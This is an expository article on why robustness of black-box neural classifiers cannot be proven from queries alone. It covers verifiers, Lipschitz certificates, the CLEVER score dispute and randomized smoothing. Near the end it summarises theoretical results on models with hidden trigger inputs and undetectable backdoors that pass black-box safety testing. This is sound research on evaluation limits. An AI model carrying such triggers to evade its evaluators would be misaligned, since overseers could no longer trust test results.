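# Why robustness cannot be proven for black-box neural networks with artificial features

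## What does it mean to prove that a neural network is robust?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. The network is robust, or stable, if small changes to its input don't change its answer. Engineers can test for robustness by trying out changed inputs and checking the answers, but a proof must also cover the changes nobody tried. There is an argument that no such proof is possible for a large class of networks, and that even a proof about their features would establish little about the world.

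### From waveform to label

A classifier is a network that picks one label from a fixed list. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) treats it as a function from n real numbers to m real numbers, one per class, where the label is the class with the largest output. The function consists of layers, and a typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A network with one input and one ReLU might compute max(0, 2x + 1). A convolutional layer applies the same small function, called a kernel, to every region of its input.

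For sound, a classifier turns a waveform into features and the features into a label. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly standard version to recognise spoken keywords. The input is a one-second recording, a waveform x of 16,000 numbers. A fixed formula computes the energy in 64 frequency bands, on a logarithmic scale, for each window of 400 samples, with successive windows starting 160 samples apart. This gives a grid of roughly 64 by 100 numbers, called the log-mel features. A convolutional network then turns the grid into 12 scores, and the highest score determines the label. The whole classifier is f(x) = h(ψ(x)), where the feature map ψ turns the waveform into features and h is the network.

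Log-mel energies are engineered features because people chose their formula. h also contains learned features, which depend on weights set during training. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) calls each unit in the layer just before the final decision a feature, so a feature is a function from the whole input to one real number. The output of a convolutional filter in an earlier layer is a learned feature in the same sense. The distinction between engineered and learned features is not sharp. Park and colleagues point to "learnable front ends", where training adjusts the stage that engineers usually fix by hand.

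### A claim about every point

Let S(x) be the perturbation set, meaning the exact set of changed inputs under consideration. Then f is robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x).

Most work takes S(x) to be a ball around x. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lets each coordinate change by at most ε, so no sample in a waveform shifts by more than ε. Park and colleagues limit the Euclidean length of the change, and the same limit allows either one loud click or a faint hiss across the whole second.

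Definitions also differ on whether the label has to be correct. Kaulen and colleagues require the correct label throughout the ball. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, require only the label that the network gives at x, so a classifier that answers "left" to every recording counts as perfectly robust. There is a good reason to require less. As Albarghouthi points out, nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, so full correctness cannot be stated precisely enough to prove, whereas one can prove that the label does not change anywhere in a given set.

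Robustness is hard to prove because it must hold for every allowed waveform. Suppose each of the 16,000 samples can stay the same or move one step up or down on the recorder's digital scale. That allows 3^16,000 different waveforms, a number with more than 7,600 digits. If the samples can take any real value in that range, there are infinitely many waveforms.

People ask for proofs of robustness because of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin show one in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, where a network correctly labels a photograph as a peacock but labels a visually identical copy as a scorpion. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that a network for recognizing four spoken keywords had 99% accuracy on its test set, but 0% after an attack altered the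 spectrograms.

A neural network can be accurate and withstand strong attacks even when software fails to prove that it is robust. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, tested networks on images of handwritten digits, letting each pixel change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. One network, trained on attacked images, classified 99.47% of the test images correctly, and 98.97% under strong attacks. The share of images with a proof was about zero. The proving software had 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images and finished none of them. Another network with the same architecture, trained with a method designed to make robustness provable, classified 98.87% of the images correctly without attacks and 98.27% under attack, and the software found proofs for 98.26%.

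Anyone choosing by test accuracy or by resistance to attacks would take the network without proofs. Its lack of proofs doesn't show that it is fragile, and it may well be robust on nearly 99% of the images. But attacks are heuristic searches, and Kaulen and colleagues note that they can miss adversarial inputs that exist. Test accuracy checks one point per image and an attack checks some more points nearby, while a proof has to cover every point in the ball.

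### One input or all of them

Everything so far concerns local robustness, a property at one reference input. Proving it for one recording of "left" does not prove it for another recording of the same word. Global robustness is a claim about the whole network, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as a relation between several runs of the network on different inputs.

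Requiring any two sufficiently close inputs to get the same label is too strong a definition of global robustness. If a classifier labels one recording "left" and another "right", its answer must change somewhere on the path between them, and inputs on either side of that change can be arbitrarily close together. Usable definitions therefore make exceptions. Confidence-based global robustness requires a stable answer only where the network is sufficiently confident. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that even networks that look intuitively secure can fail this requirement, and proposes a weaker, symmetric variant. Verification is still limited to small networks. Earlier work handled 15 ReLU units, and the new method handles up to 500, with at most 561 input numbers, while the keyword recogniser starts from 16,000.

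### Certificates, verifiers and kinds of guarantee

A certificate is a proof, for one input or for many, that no change in the perturbation set alters the network's answer. A verifier is a program that searches for a certificate. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), a verifier can prove robustness, find a counterexample (a point in the set with a different label), or return an inconclusive result.

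A sound verifier never declares a network robust when it is not, so a "robust" result counts as a proof. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "inconclusive" is sound. A complete verifier, given enough time, always determines whether the network is robust. Szász and colleagues use a one-sided definition of completeness, which only requires the verifier to return "true" whenever the network is robust. An attack program that reports "robust" whenever it finds no adversarial example is complete in this sense but unsound, which is why surviving attacks does not prove that a network is robust. They also prove that a verifier that is sound for the network as a mathematical function is not necessarily sound for the network as it runs on a computer, with rounding.

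Guarantees can be deterministic or probabilistic, and there are at least two kinds of probabilistic guarantee, which are easy to confuse. In one kind, the claim covers every point, but the method used to establish it can fail with some probability. For example, Park and colleagues use randomized smoothing, which replaces a classifier by the majority vote of its answers on many noisy copies of the input. Their certificates use 10,000 noisy copies, and the probability that the sampling produces a certificate the true vote shares don't support is at most 0.001. In the other kind, the claim itself is about probability. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026) bounds the chance that a detector of fake voices misclassifies a recording after a random transformation, so some transformations may still fool it. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of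 their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) offers a looser measure, which suggests, with high probability, an upper bound on a network's average squared error over a data set under a given perturbation.

Levene and Harris need only black-box access, the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, whereas white-box access means full knowledge of the architecture and weights. The difference matters especially for the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. If each score of a classifier has Lipschitz constant at most L, then moving the input by a distance r moves each score by at most L·r. If the winning score leads the runner-up by a margin m, that lead can shrink by at most 2L·r, because one score can fall while the other rises. No change smaller than m/(2L) can therefore alter the label. With a margin of 0.6 and L = 3, this bound is a certificate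 that every input closer than 0.1 gets the same label.

Bastounis and colleagues give a simple upper bound on a network's worst-case sensitivity. It is the product of the norms of the weight matrices (how much each can stretch a vector) and the steepest slopes of the nonlinear functions in each layer. The bound is often well above the true value, but anyone with the weights can compute it.

### The ISO definitions

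Standards bodies have taken up the same ideas. ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023, Part 2 of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of software. It defines stability as the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its input changes. A stability property ties this to a specific domain, and one can phrase it as a yes-or-no question about a threshold or as an open question ("what is the largest stable domain?").

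The domain is a set of possible inputs and must be bounded by clearly defined attributes, such as the amplitude of a sound signal. A stability criterion establishes whether the property holds across that domain, "not just for a specific set of examples". For a classifier, this means checking whether the decision is the same for every input in the domain, which is the formula above with S(x) as the domain. Unlike the formula, the standard also requires someone to know beforehand that the right answer is much the same throughout the domain, so ISO advises against using the property on chaotic systems, except to compare networks.

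According to the standard, global properties are easier to specify when each input number has its own meaning, as in a system that keeps aircraft apart. When the individual numbers mean nothing by themselves, it is harder to define which inputs are valid.

Part 3 of ISO's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) went out for comment as a draft in December 2025, and ISO recorded the close of voting on 28 April 2026. The draft redefines stability as a system's ability to give the same output "under specified perturbations", so the perturbations are now part of the definition. It also separates robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. For a system that recognises German as spoken in Germany, a poor microphone or distant background speech is an in-domain problem, while Austrian German is outside the domain.

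The larger addition is a set of statistical methods. An assessor might measure how far accuracy drops on perturbed data, or estimate the probability that an answer changes, and compare the result with a threshold fixed in advance. The perturbation doesn't have to be written as a formula, because the choice of data can capture it implicitly. But the draft states that its statistical estimates of failure probability "are not sound", though they can find counterexamples.

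### The argument in premises

The argument against proofs of robustness runs as follows.

1. Black-box access yields the network's answers at finitely many inputs. Robustness is a claim about infinitely many. So queries cannot settle whether a network is robust.
2. Features are constructs. Engineers choose the formulas for some of them and training produces the rest. A change in the features therefore need not be a change in the world, and a proof about a feature ball (all feature vectors within a given distance of the original, whether or not a real input produces them) need not be a proof about sounds.
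3. No method of proof covers all networks and all data.

The conclusion is that nobody can prove robustness for black-box networks with artificial features.

A reader could accept any one of these premises while rejecting the others. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm for a Spatial Use Case* (2025) describes a case where only one of the first two applies. Its anomaly classifier turns raw data into histograms and feeds these to two small networks, each with a single layer of ten units. A verifier with access to the weights always reaches a definite answer on networks of that size. The premise about queries does not apply, because the verifier is not restricted to them. The premise about features still applies, since the proof covers the histograms but not the processing that produced them.

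A commercial service that accepts raw waveforms and returns labels is nearly the reverse case. Its users can only query it, but they can define their perturbation set on the waveform, without mentioning any feature. The premise about generality does not depend on either situation. How far a method of proof extends beyond the networks and data where it works remains an open question even for someone who has the weights and works directly on the raw recording.

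## Can querying a network ever prove that it is robust?

Suppose a company offers the keyword recogniser as an online service. A customer can upload recordings and read the returned labels, and wants to prove that one recording x of "left" keeps its label throughout a perturbation set S(x). A single query inside S(x) that returns "right" would disprove this. The customer can prove it only if they know something about the network or the perturbation set that limits what the unseen answers can be.

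### A second network with the same answers

Suppose a verifier queries the network f at x and n other points, possibly choosing each point based on earlier answers, and then returns "robust". If S(x) is infinite, it contains a point z that the verifier did not query. Let g be the function that agrees with f everywhere except at z, where it gives a different label.

If we run the same verifier on g, the first query is the same and gets the same answer, so the second query is the same too, and so on. The verifier ends with the same information it had about f, so it returns "robust" again. But g is not robust at x, because z lies in S(x) and has a different label. A sound verifier never declares a non-robust function robust, so without further assumptions it can never return "robust" for any network, even one that labels every recording "left".

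Strictly speaking, g is not a neural network. The scores of a ReLU network vary continuously, so its label can't flip at one isolated point. A narrow spike gets around this. Measure distance by adding up the absolute differences between samples, choose r smaller than the distance from z to every queried point, and define

s(x′) = H · max(0, 1 − ‖x′ − z‖₁ / r).

This function equals H at z and zero at every queried point. ReLU units can compute it exactly, because |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t). For a one-second recording, 32,000 units compute the 16,000 absolute differences and one more unit produces the spike. Adding s to the score for "right" gives a ReLU network that matches f on every query, and if H is large enough, "right" outscores "left" at z. The network matches f's scores as well as its labels on those queries, so seeing the scores doesn't help the verifier.

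A verifier that chooses its queries at random can still return "robust" for a non-robust network. If S(x) has N points and z is equally likely to be any of them, n queries include z with probability at most n/N. A verifier that returns "robust" for f with probability 0.95 will therefore return it for some non-robust g with probability at least 0.95 − n/N.

Query answers alone can't prove that f is robust, because they can't rule out such a spike. This doesn't mean that f is fragile, or that training would ever produce a spike. A proof may be possible given prior knowledge that rules spikes out, such as a limit on how steep the network can be.

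### Finite perturbation sets

The argument relies on there being an unqueried point, so it fails if the verifier can query every point. Suppose the customer only cares about playing the recording at 100 volume settings. If a query at each setting returns "left", the 100 queries prove that the network is robust for that recording at those settings, as long as the service is deterministic and the company doesn't change the network between queries.

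Checking every variant quickly becomes impractical. If 20 samples of the waveform can each stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3^20 variants, or about 3.5 billion. At a thousand queries a second, checking them takes 40 days. If all 16,000 samples can vary this way, there are the 3^16,000 variants counted earlier, or about 10^7634. A machine running at a billion a second since the Big Bang would have made roughly 4 × 10^26 queries. Even a verifier that had checked every variant but one would have no proof, since the last one could be z.

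### What helps if the classifier is simple

A customer may know what kind of classifier the company uses without knowing its parameters. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) works out how much this helps in some very simple cases. The verifier receives a random sample of inputs and a budget of label queries. It must estimate the share of inputs that the classifier either gets wrong or labels differently somewhere in the perturbation set. The same budget must be enough for every classifier of the given kind and any distribution of data.

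For example, suppose the inputs are points in the plane, and a classifier labels points on one side of a straight line 1 and points on the other side 0. The perturbation set is the diamond of points whose horizontal and vertical distances from x add up to at most 1 (the ℓ1 ball). Its corners are one unit to the left of, to the right of, above and below x.

If the decision boundary is a straight line, querying the diamond's four corners settles whether the label is constant inside it. Each side of the line is convex, meaning the segment between any two points on one side stays on that side. Every point of the diamond is a weighted average of the corners, so if the corners share a label, the whole diamond does. If they don't, the label changes inside the diamond. The share of inputs that are vulnerable or misclassified can then be estimated from a random sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, a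 standard bound on sampling error, 738 random inputs give an estimate within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Each input requires five queries (the input and its four corners), for a total of 3,690.

The same reasoning works for linear classifiers in higher dimensions, but the number of corners to check depends on the shape of the ball. For a one-second recording, the diamond has 32,000 corners. If each sample can instead change by up to a fixed amount, the perturbation set is a cube with 2^16,000 corners, which is far too many to check.

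In the plane, the set of points within ordinary (ℓ2) distance 1 of x is a disc. A disc has no corners, and a straight line can cut a sliver off it anywhere along the edge. A hundred evenly spaced queries on the edge leave room for a sliver about 0.0005 deep that contains none of them. More queries still leave room for a sliver, though a thinner one.

Ashtiani and colleagues prove that no deterministic verifier can avoid this, and leave randomised verifiers to future work. In their proof, all the data sit at the centre of the disc, and an opponent answers the queries before choosing a line. Each answer rules out some lines, but the opponent always leaves one that just touches the disc, along with close neighbours on both sides of it. The opponent can then make either verdict wrong by choosing a remaining line that cuts the disc if the verifier returns "robust", or one that misses it if the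 verifier returns "not robust".

Queries can still prove robustness for many of these classifiers. When the line is far from the disc, the verifier can query the four corners of a square drawn around the disc. If all four have the same label, so does everything inside the square, which gives a sound certificate of robustness. Lines that almost touch the disc are harder, and no fixed number of queries is enough to settle all of them.

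That suggests allowing the verifier a small tolerance. Suppose it must return "not robust" if the label changes within distance 1, must return "robust" if the label is constant out to 1.01, and may return either in between. It can then query the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the circles of radius 1 and 1.01. With k corners on the outer circle, the sides of the polygon come within 1.01 · cos(π/k) of the centre. This must be at least 1, so the smallest k that works is 23. If all 23 labels agree, the inner disc has a single label, and if they don't, the label changes within 1.01. Reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the number of queries to 223, so a hundred times the precision takes about ten times as many queries.

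Slack doesn't help with some simple classes, such as the classifiers that label a single point 1 and everything else 0. Whatever the verifier queries, the special point can be somewhere else, either inside the inner disc or outside the outer one. The two-network argument therefore applies even to a class this simple. Learning theory usually measures a class's complexity by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. Single-point classifiers have VC dimension 1 and half-planes have 3, so a class can be simpler by this measure and still be harder to certify.

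### Witness sets

The successful cases all have a witness set. Ashtiani and colleagues define this as a set of points, fixed in advance for a given x, whose labels determine, for every classifier in the class, whether the answer changes anywhere in the perturbation set. The four corners of the diamond are a witness set for half-planes.

They also give a condition that guarantees a finite witness set. For each classifier, the points in the ball that it labels 1 form a region, which may be empty. A nonempty region is minimal if it contains no other classifier's nonempty region. Minimal regions for label 0 are defined the same way. If there are finitely many minimal regions across both labels, one well-chosen point from each, together with x, makes a witness set.

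For half-planes and the diamond, the smallest regions are the four corners. If the ball is a round disc instead, a line can touch it at any point on its edge, so there are infinitely many smallest regions. For single-point classifiers, every point of the ball is a smallest region. ReLU networks of unrestricted size are no better than single-point classifiers, because the spike s can be placed at any point and made arbitrarily narrow.

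Surviving an attack can also prove that a classifier is robust, if the attack meets certain conditions. Suppose an attack's queries are all fixed in advance, and the attack finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, for every classifier in some class. Ashtiani and colleagues point out that these queries then form a witness set, so any classifier in the class that survives the attack is robust. The attacks that researchers run on real networks don't have this guarantee.

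Too few queries can hide a network's weaknesses from both attackers and testers. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) treat black-box and white-box access as two ends of a scale measured by the number of queries, since an attacker with infinitely many queries would know the classifying function exactly. They ask how many queries an attacker needs to cause at least half as many errors as one who knows the function exactly could. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the training algorithm, but not the training examples.

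One example is a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, on a toy task with two parallel line segments. The number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. This is reassuring for a defender whose attacker can make only a few queries, but it also means that a classifier can withstand a thousand attacks in testing and still have many adversarial examples.

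### One query and a known Lipschitz constant

The most useful thing to know about a neural network before querying it is a limit on how steeply its scores can change. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, sharpen the Lipschitz certificate described earlier. They bound the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the winning score and a rival's score, rather than bounding each score separately. If the difference at x is m and its Lipschitz constant is at most L, the rival cannot overtake the winner at any distance from x less than m/L. With several rivals, the certified radius is the smallest of these distances.

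In the earlier example, the margin is 0.6 and the certified radius is 0.1. Each score's constant is at most 3, so the constant of the difference between two scores could be as high as 6. If the customer knows that the difference's constant is at most 4, the certified radius grows to 0.15.

If the service returns scores, one query is enough to prove robustness within distance m/L. The two-network argument no longer applies, because a spike that changed the label within that distance would have to be steeper than the limit L.

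The customer still needs to know L, but queries can only give a lower bound on it. The slope between two queries is the difference between their outputs divided by the distance between their inputs, and L must be at least as large as the steepest slope observed. Queries can't give an upper bound, because adding the spike s leaves every observed slope unchanged while the true L grows without limit as r shrinks.

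*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) makes the same point in statistical terms. The Lipschitz constant is a supremum over the whole input space, so data that leave out some inputs cannot give an upper bound on it. They can give a lower confidence bound, which the paper proves is consistent, meaning that under its assumptions the bound approaches the true constant as the data grow. But a certificate based on an underestimate of the constant can claim too large a radius. If L is 6 and the estimate is 2, the margin of 0.6 yields a "certified" radius of 0.3, when the true constant allows only 0.1.

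*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) notes that estimating the Lipschitz constant from random evaluations gets harder as the dimension grows, whatever the function. For example, in a space of 16,000 dimensions, a ball with half the radius of another has only 2^−16,000 of its volume. A network could be extremely steep throughout the smaller ball, and uniform random samples from the larger one would almost certainly all miss it.

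An upper bound on L must therefore come from the weights, a known restriction on the network's design, or a procedure wrapped around the black box, such as randomized smoothing.

### The CLEVER score

In a well-known 2018 paper, Weng and colleagues tried to estimate L by sampling anyway. They wanted a robustness measure that did not depend on any particular attack and could handle large image classifiers, for which exact verification was infeasible. They called it CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness).

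CLEVER draws random points in a ball around an image and computes the gradient of the score difference at each one, since the largest gradient norm in the ball is the local Lipschitz constant, L. Sampling will probably miss that maximum, so CLEVER extrapolates using extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. In the experiments, it sampled 500 batches of 1,024 points and fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest gradient norm from each batch. This distribution has a finite upper limit, which CLEVER uses as its estimate of L. The CLEVER score is the margin divided by that estimate, capped at the radius of the ball.

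For nearly all the images, the curves fitted well enough that a standard statistical test could not reject the reverse Weibull distribution. The scores were also usually smaller than the changes that real attacks needed, as a lower bound should be. But on Inception-v3, a large image classifier, the score exceeded the size of a successful adversarial change for up to 25% of images, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues noted that the excess was fairly small, but in each of these cases there was an adversarial example within the supposedly safe distance.

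Computing these gradients requires the weights. The same experiments included an older method, published by Wood and Zhang in 1996, that estimates the constant from slopes between pairs of sampled points. A customer with query access could use this method because it needs only the outputs, but it did much worse. On a seven-layer network for small colour images, it estimated an average safe distance of about 2.5, but attacks aimed at a randomly chosen label succeeded with an average change to the image of 0.37.

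*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, April 2018) raised the main objection to CLEVER, that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." Its counterexample places a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network, rounding each input number to one of 255 levels per unit. The rounding barely affects how the network works, but the output is flat between steps, so random points almost surely have zero gradient. CLEVER then treats the network as constant and gives it an excellent robustness score.

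A staircase has jumps, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and falls outside CLEVER's stated scope. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep, narrow ramp, which makes the constant finite. Narrower ramps are less likely to contain a sampled point, so this is the spike argument with ramps spread across the whole input space. He also cautioned that ordinary computer rounding can flatten gradients in the same way, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user who gets a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

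Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in October 2018 with *On Extensions of CLEVER*, which showed that someone who knows about the staircase can skip it when computing gradients by treating the rounded input as if it were the original. They tested this on a 121-layer image classifier with colours rounded to three bits per channel. For the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 with it, so the rounding no longer inflated the score.

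This answers the staircase example for anyone who can inspect the network, but it doesn't turn the estimate into a bound, and it doesn't help the customer of an online service. Weng and colleagues state that CLEVER is a white-box tool for network designers. They distinguish this use from the black-box setting, where gradients have to be estimated from differences between outputs and a staircase does make those estimates fail.

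### What random tests can establish

Queries can support a weaker claim, about how often the network fails rather than whether it ever does. If a randomly drawn test reveals a failure with probability p, then n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs about ln(20)/p tests, or roughly 3/p. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a one-in-a-thousand failure, which takes 2,996 tests. A one-in-a-million failure takes about 3 million.

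After 3 million tests without a failure, we can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. This requires no assumptions about the network, only that the tests are independent draws from the distribution the claim is about. But the guarantee is much weaker than robustness, because an attacker needs only one adversarial example. If one in a million of the 10^7634 variants of a recording gets the wrong label, there are 10^7628 adversarial examples.

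The rate also holds only for the distribution of the tests. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and then sold to someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip. To analyse such cases, he compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except on certain "trigger" inputs. Let p be the share of triggers among the test inputs, q their share in actual use, and G the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and others, on a scale from 0 to 1. A passive tester, who draws n random test inputs and sees only the outputs, must then have an expected error in estimating the risk in use of at least

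(qG/4) · (1 − p)^n

for at least one of the two models.

All n tests miss the triggers with probability at least (1 − p)^n, and in that case the two models give identical answers. Their true risks differ by at least qG, so any estimate is off by at least qG/2 for one of them. Because the tester can't tell which model is being tested, the error is at least this large half the time, and the two halvings give the factor of 4.

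Suppose triggers make up one in a million test inputs but a tenth of the inputs in use, G is 1, and the tester runs 100,000 tests. The bound is then about 0.023. The true risk in this example could be 0 or 0.1, so an unavoidable expected error of 0.023 is substantial.

An adaptive tester, who can choose each query after seeing earlier answers, faces a much weaker bound:

(pG/4) · (1 − np).

With the same numbers this is about 0.0000002, smaller than the passive bound by a factor of roughly q/p, or 100,000. The bound contains p where the passive one has q because the proof scatters the triggers with a random hash function, which gives every query the same chance p of hitting one, however cleverly the tester chooses it. But the inputs that arrive in actual use also hit triggers with probability p on average, so the hidden risk is tiny too. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a tester who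 thinks to try snow could miss a large risk.

Both bounds are worst-case results. They assume that the unsafe model gives no sign of its trigger on any other input, and that the tester has no data from actual use. Srivastava says the bounds don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. It is unknown whether any testing method can match the bounds.

Even an adaptive tester can miss a large risk if someone else has a secret that lets them construct triggers. In Srivastava's version, which relies on unproven but standard cryptographic assumptions, every input in actual use is a trigger, yet no tester with realistic computing power can tell the unsafe model from the safe one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) has a related result. It implies that, under such assumptions, no efficient program that only queries a classifier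 can reliably certify a perfectly robust one without also certifying one in which every input has an adversarial example.

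## Does adding random noise give a black box a guarantee?

Queries alone can't rule out a narrow spike between the queried points. The customer of the keyword service can get around this by adding random noise to many copies of the recording, submitting them all, and using the most common label instead of the network's answer for the original recording. This majority vote can only change gradually as the recording changes, however spiky the network is, so query access is enough to certify it. This method, called randomized smoothing, is the strongest reply to the claim that black boxes can't have guarantees.

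### The procedure

Most later work builds on the version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The network f is the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each number in the input. The customer certifies g at a recording x as follows.

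1. Submit a small batch of noisy copies (Cohen and colleagues use 100) and note the most common label, say "left".
2. Submit a larger, fresh batch of n copies and count how many get the label "left".
3. Use the count to compute a lower bound p on the true probability that a noisy copy gets this label. The bound is wrong with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, certify that g returns "left" for every input closer to x than R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

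Distance here is Euclidean (ℓ2). Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a normal variable has probability p of falling below its mean plus Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 9,930 of 10,000 noisy copies get the label "left". The observed share is 0.993, and the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the certified radius is about 1.16.

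This formula assumes the worst case, in which all the remaining votes go to a single rival. If the customer also has an upper bound q on the probability of the strongest rival, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be larger.

### Why the theorem holds for any network

Let A be the set of all inputs that f labels "left". The noisy copies of x form a cloud, and at least a share p of it lies in A. Moving x by a distance r moves the cloud by r, so some of it may leave A.

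How much can leave depends on the shape of A. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on hypothesis tests, the worst shape is a half-space: everything on one side of a flat boundary, with the cloud moving straight towards the other side. The share in A then falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

and no other set that starts with the share p can fall further. This is above one half exactly when r is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). In the example, a share of 99% can fall to 63% at distance 1, and it reaches 50% at 1.16.

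This argument holds for a network with any weights, architecture or steepness, because every classifier has some set A and the half-space is the worst case for all of them. A narrow spike contains almost none of the cloud, so it hardly affects the vote.

Cohen and colleagues also cite a later result that if s(x) is the share of votes for a label, then Φ⁻¹(s(x)) has Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ. Smoothing therefore creates a function whose steepness has a known upper limit, which queries can't establish for the original network.

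R is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the bounds on the votes alone. For any change longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier that satisfies the same bounds but whose majority vote flips under that change. For a two-class linear classifier, smoothing changes no answers, and R equals the distance to the decision boundary if the vote shares are known exactly.

### How the number of copies caps the radius

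The customer has only a finite number of votes, so even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), which is less than 1. The largest radius the customer can certify this way is therefore σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), even for a network that gives every input the same label.

With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the cap is 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.23 for 1,000, 1.60 for 10,000 and 1.91 for 100,000. A million copies raise it only to 2.17. The cap grows in proportion to the noise, but more noise also makes the recording harder to recognise.

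Using fewer copies shrinks the certified radius less when the vote is not close to unanimous. If 90% of copies agree, cutting their number from 100,000 to 1,000 reduces the radius from about 0.63 to 0.55. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) derive scaling laws for this effect and conclude that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies than usual can be used with little loss.

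### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g. The service's own network f can still have an adversarial example right next to x, and anyone who submits a single clean recording is exposed to it. The customer gets the guarantee only by using the vote instead of the network's direct answer.

Even then, nobody can compute g exactly, because that would take infinitely many copies. In practice, the customer predicts with a smaller vote and abstains if the vote is too close. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues found that this procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. They point out that an attacker's change slightly smaller than R can bring the vote so close to a tie that the system abstains most of the time, even though g's answer stays the same.

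The 0.001 is the chance that a certificate is false, not the share of changes within the radius that may succeed. If the customer issues 1,000 certificates, on average at most one will be false.

The vote must also include every copy, because the theorem depends on the winning label's share of all the copies. A service might refuse to label recordings when its confidence is low. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that counting only the labeled copies can produce false certificates. If a system discards nine copies in ten and 90% of the remainder agree, the winning label has 90% of the counted votes but only 9% of all the copies.

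A simple counterexample has a single input number, noise with σ = 1, and a filter that keeps only answers with confidence above 0.9. At the point −0.1, the winning label gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, which gives a supposed radius of 0.19, but the majority flips at 0, which is 0.1 away. Using each label's share of all the copies, including the discarded ones, gives a radius of exactly 0.1. Dropping copies is harmless if the inputs that survive the filter form a convex set, but a customer with only query access cannot know whether they do.

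### Networks that can't cope with noise

The theorem holds for any network, but the radius may be zero. A network trained only on clean recordings may give nearly random labels to noisy ones, and then no label gets a majority. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply without such training. (Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that get the correct label and a certificate of at least the stated radius.) The need for such training is a serious problem for the customer of an online service, who can't retrain the network.

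One solution, called denoised smoothing, is to clean up each noisy copy before submitting it. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the network together form another base classifier. The customer adds the noise, runs the denoiser on their own computer, and sends the result to the service.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images step by step and are already trained to remove noise. Using an off-the-shelf diffusion model and classifier without further training, they reached 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5. This was 14 percentage points higher than the best previous result by any method.

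The denoiser makes mistakes, though, which Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. A diffusion model estimates the noise and subtracts it, so the result is the clean image plus the model's error, scaled by the noise level. The classifier then receives images that differ slightly from its training images. To correct for this, the researchers searched for noise that made the denoised image as hard as possible to classify, and trained the classifier on the results. In their ImageNet tests, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 62% for an unmodified classifier, 68% after training on ordinary denoised images, and 74% with their method. At radius 3, the figures were 13%, 22% and 29%.

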